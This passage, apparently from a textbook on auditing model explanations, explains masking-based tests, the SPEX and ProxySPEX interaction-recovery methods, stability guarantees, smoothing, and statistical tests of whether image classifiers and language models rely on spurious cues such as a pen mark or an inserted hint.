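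A witness pair for patch 12 proves that the classifier responds to the pixels in that patch, but the cause could be the grey square rather than the missing ink. To find out which, the auditor can replace the patch with the same area of an unmarked film, or paste the pen mark onto unmarked films. Pasting it onto randomly chosen films also shows how often this mark, in this position, changes a decision.

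### Keeping masked inputs realistic

A random mask hides half the patches on average, which produces images unlike those the classifier was built for. The earlier objections to unrealistic inputs therefore apply, but the auditor can reduce the problem by hiding only a few patches at a time.

The exact flip test can start from the complete image. If the function on masked versions has degree at most 3, the auditor needs to flip patch 12 only with at most two of the other 11 patches masked. This takes 67 pairs of images, none with more than three patches masked. In the example, masking patch 6 is enough to reveal the effect of the pen mark. With 196 patches, the same test takes 19,111 pairs. Without a degree bound, a negative result applies only to the pairs tested.

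The auditor can repeat the test with several kinds of mask. A change that occurs with grey patches, blurred patches and patches from other films probably comes from what the mask removed. Masking also affects some models more than others. Jin and colleagues found that transformers lost accuracy more gradually under random masking than ResNets, an older type of image network, and suggest this is because transformers see masked inputs in training.

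### Recovering the polynomial for longer inputs

A prompt of 1,000 words has 2^1000 masked versions. The method in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) needs about 43,000 queries for inputs of this length. It assumes that a few terms of the polynomial, each with few features, account for most of the model's output. The output is a score, such as how positive the model rates a review or how likely the model is to repeat its original answer.

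SPEX uses the polynomial in which features take the values −1 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Pick eight random sets of words and query the model on all 256 masks made by combining them. A standard calculation turns the 256 scores into 256 totals, each of which adds up the coefficients of many terms. If few terms are large, most totals contain at most one large term.
2. Repeat this with certain words flipped in every mask. A term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the flipped words, so the pattern of sign changes shows which words it contains.
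3. Subtract the terms found so far from the totals, which may expose others, and continue until no more appear.

For a 1,000-word input, flipping one word at a time in step 2 would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead uses an error-correcting code, a technique for repairing garbled digital messages, to choose which words to flip. With this method, 55 repetitions are enough, even if smaller terms disturb some of the signs. SPEX runs this procedure on three separate choices of random sets, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries. With Kang and colleagues' settings, it can find terms of up to about five words.

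For short inputs, SPEX is wasteful. Its formula gives 21,504 queries for 12 patches, although only 4,096 masked versions exist.

Kang and colleagues tested the recovered polynomials on 10,000 new random masks per input. They report R², which is 1 if the polynomial predicts every score exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. The last column shows the best result from methods that score each part separately.

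| Task | Parts per input | Terms found, on average | R² with SPEX | R² without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (words) | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews (words) | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews (words) | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (words) | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions about several Wikipedia articles (sentences) | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
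| Questions about several Wikipedia articles (sentences) | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence term contained exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. This is good evidence that the model used the right information, but it could also have used other information.

A word missing from the recovered polynomial may still matter, as with the earlier search for large coefficients. If R² is 0.71, the polynomial leaves 29 per cent of the variance unexplained, and terms containing the missing word could account for all of it. Flipping the word could then change the score by a root mean square of up to 1.1 standard deviations. An auditor who suspects a particular phrase should therefore flip it directly.

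### Using fewer queries

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matches SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the queries. It queries the model on random masks and trains a collection of small decision trees to predict the scores. It then calculates the trees' polynomial exactly and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough for film reviews and image captions. The experiments used about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for an input with 100 parts.

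The method also assumes that when a set of features has a large term, its subsets do too. To check this, Butler and colleagues took the largest terms SPEX found, removed one feature at a time, and counted how often the smaller set's term was also among the largest. This was true more than 80 per cent of the time for both reviews and captions.

The assumption holds for a model that responds only when two cues are both present, because its polynomial has terms for each cue as well as for the pair. It fails for a model that responds when exactly one of two cues is present, because that polynomial has only a constant and a term for the pair. The decision trees performed poorly in simulations where every term contained exactly five features, so ProxySPEX could miss this kind of reliance altogether.

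### Checking that few terms matter

The simplest check, given in the table, compares the polynomial's predictions with the model's scores on new masks. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many terms are important, and a low R² would reveal this. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets, so an auditor should repeat the check for each new application.

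A high R² provides little evidence about the complete prompt, because a random mask of a 1,000-word prompt almost always keeps between 450 and 550 words. Suppose a model changes its answer only when ten particular words are all visible. Only one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten, so ignoring this rule hardly lowers R², yet the rule determines the answer to the complete prompt. The auditor should therefore also compare predictions with scores on masks that remove only a few words.

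The same ten-word rule is a single term when features are coded as 0 and 1, but has 1,024 tiny terms of equal size when they are coded as −1 and 1. So evidence that a model has few important terms in one form of the polynomial does not necessarily carry over to the other.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists three conditions under which a network should have few important interactions between parts of its input:

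- Interactions above a certain size have no effect.
- The average output falls steadily as more parts are masked.
- It does not fall too sharply.

An auditor can check the second and third conditions by estimating the average output for each number of masked parts. The first condition is a degree bound, which sampling cannot establish.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions closely reproduced language models' outputs on all masked versions of a prompt. This supports the assumption, at least for those prompts.

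### Guarantees for explanations

Many explanation methods select the parts of an input that seem most important, but the selection can be fragile. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows a picture that a classifier labels "goldfish" when it sees only the selected patches, but "axolotl" when it sees one more. These two masked images are a witness pair for the added patch. In an example from Jin and colleagues, adding three patches changes the label from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef", so at least one of the three is relevant.

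Xue and colleagues call an explanation stable if revealing any of the hidden parts never changes the decision, so a stable explanation is a certificate on the masked versions of an input. Checking stability exactly can take a very large number of queries, so Jin and colleagues instead estimate a stability rate, which is the share of all sets of up to r hidden parts that can be revealed without changing the decision.

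Their method tries random additions and counts how many preserve the decision. To estimate the rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

samples, regardless of the number of parts. The experiments used 150 samples, which estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points with 90 per cent confidence. Reducing the error to one point with 99 per cent confidence would take about 26,500.

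Jin and colleagues also offer a sampling test for "hard" stability, which means that adding up to r parts never changes the decision. If 22 random additions all preserve the decision, an auditor can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that at most 10 per cent of additions would change it, but not that none would.

The difference matters for spurious inputs. Suppose an explanation shows 49 of 196 patches, and exactly one of the 147 hidden patches would reverse the decision if revealed. If r = 1, 150 random additions have a 36 per cent chance of missing that patch, while revealing each hidden patch in turn is certain to find it within 147 queries.

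A perfectly stable explanation can consist entirely of a spurious input. In the 12-patch example, the classifier reports cancer whenever the pen mark is visible, so the pen mark alone has a stability rate of 100 per cent. Stability shows that the selected parts are enough for the decision, whether or not they are good reasons for it.

### What smoothing does

Smoothing replaces a model's output with its average over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. When the model is written as a polynomial in 0/1 variables, this multiplies a term with k features by λ^k, so interactions among many features shrink the most.

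Xue and colleagues guarantee hard stability by smoothing the model. The guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) additional parts, which is two at λ = 0.25. Stronger smoothing raises this limit but makes the model less accurate, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed model.

Jin and colleagues show that milder smoothing can also help. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the stability rate, and smoothing multiplies the gap between this bound and 100 per cent by λ. At λ = 0.5, a bound of 80 per cent would rise to 90 per cent. This assumes that the score can still change by the same amount without changing the decision.

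Smoothing does not remove reliance on a spurious input, and it can make that reliance worse. At λ = 0.5, the polynomial for the 12-patch X-ray becomes

0.25x₆x₇ + 0.5x₁₂ − 0.125x₆x₇x₁₂.

After smoothing, the complete image scores 0.625, and the image without the pen mark scores 0.25. If the threshold is 0.5, masking the pen mark reverses the decision, which it did not do before smoothing.

Jin and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 images, each divided into 196 patches, and 10,653 short Twitter texts. They compared several explanation methods, each selecting a quarter of the parts. For image models, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on masked inputs, gave the most stable explanations. All the methods did better than random selection. The differences were much less clear for RoBERTa, the language model.

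Mild smoothing generally increased stability. The ResNets benefited most, and RoBERTa benefited more than the image transformer. The gains were largest when few parts were added. Jin and colleagues caution that their results depend on how the auditor masks parts and how many parts each explanation selects.

### Adding and removing cues in prompts

An auditor can test whether a language model relies on a phrase by asking the same question with and without it. Kang and colleagues do this with a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. A final sentence adds that pulling the lever could cause physical strain. The small language model Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 11.8 per cent of 1,000 runs. Removing the final sentence raised this to 20.8 per cent, even though the sentence gives another reason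 not to pull the lever.

The difference is 9.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.8 to 12.2 if the second figure also comes from 1,000 runs. This estimates the sentence's effect on one prompt, not its influence across many prompts.

Counting changed answers would give a misleading figure here because the model's answers vary from run to run.

| Comparison | Share of answers that would differ |
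|---|---|
| Two separate runs of the original prompt | 20.8% |
| One run with the sentence and one without | 27.7% |
| Minimum needed to explain the change in accuracy | 9.0% |

The first figure matches the accuracy without the sentence only by coincidence. An auditor who reported an influence of 27.7 per cent would mostly be measuring random variation. The minimum of 9.0 per cent is a safer estimate. Alternatively, the auditor can turn off random sampling so that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Each changed answer then gives a witness pair.

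Suppose an auditor adds "I think the answer is B" to each of 500 questions. If 40 answers change, the estimated influence of the added sentence is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.9 to 10.7. If none change, the influence is below 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

Any added text might change some answers, so the auditor also needs a control. Suppose a neutral sentence of the same length changes 12 answers in another 500 questions. The hint then changes answers 5.6 percentage points more often than the control, with an interval of about 2.9 to 8.3 points. The 40 answers that changed with the hint still prove that the model responds to the added sentence, but only the excess over the control is evidence that it responds to the hint.

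### Cues that come in many forms

The same hint could appear as a user's opinion, a remark attributed to a professor, or a tick next to one of the answers. One form may change a model's answer when another does not, so a negative result applies only to the forms the auditor tried.

Mixing the wordings in one test can hide an effect. Suppose the auditor has 20 wordings and only one of them changes the model's answer, on 8 per cent of questions. If the auditor picks a wording at random for each question, the overall influence is 0.4 per cent, and a test with 500 questions has a 13 per cent chance of finding no changes. Testing each wording on 500 questions would almost certainly detect the effect, but would take 10,000 pairs of prompts.

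### Cues that work only together

In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative. Kang and colleagues point out that scoring words separately rates both "never" and "fails" as positive, which hides that their effect comes from the combination.

GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem incorrectly 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors mainly to the word "trolley". SPEX identified a harmful interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the original puzzle. An auditor could check this by rewording the puzzle without those terms and counting how often the answer changes.

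An auditor who inserts one cue at a time will miss reliance that requires two cues together. With 20 possible cues, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Rather than testing each combination separately, it is better to insert a random selection of the other 19 cues and then flip the cue under audit. If the model responds only when two particular cues are both present, each has an influence of 1/2, so seven random selections leave less than a 1 per cent chance of missing the reliance. If the response requires three cues, 17 selections are enough to stay below the same limit.

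Testing only random combinations of the 20 cues fails when any one cue is enough to trigger the output. Each cue's influence is then only one in 524,288, because adding or removing it changes the output only when the other 19 are absent. Adding a single cue to a clean prompt reveals the reliance, so the auditor should test each cue both alone and in random combinations.
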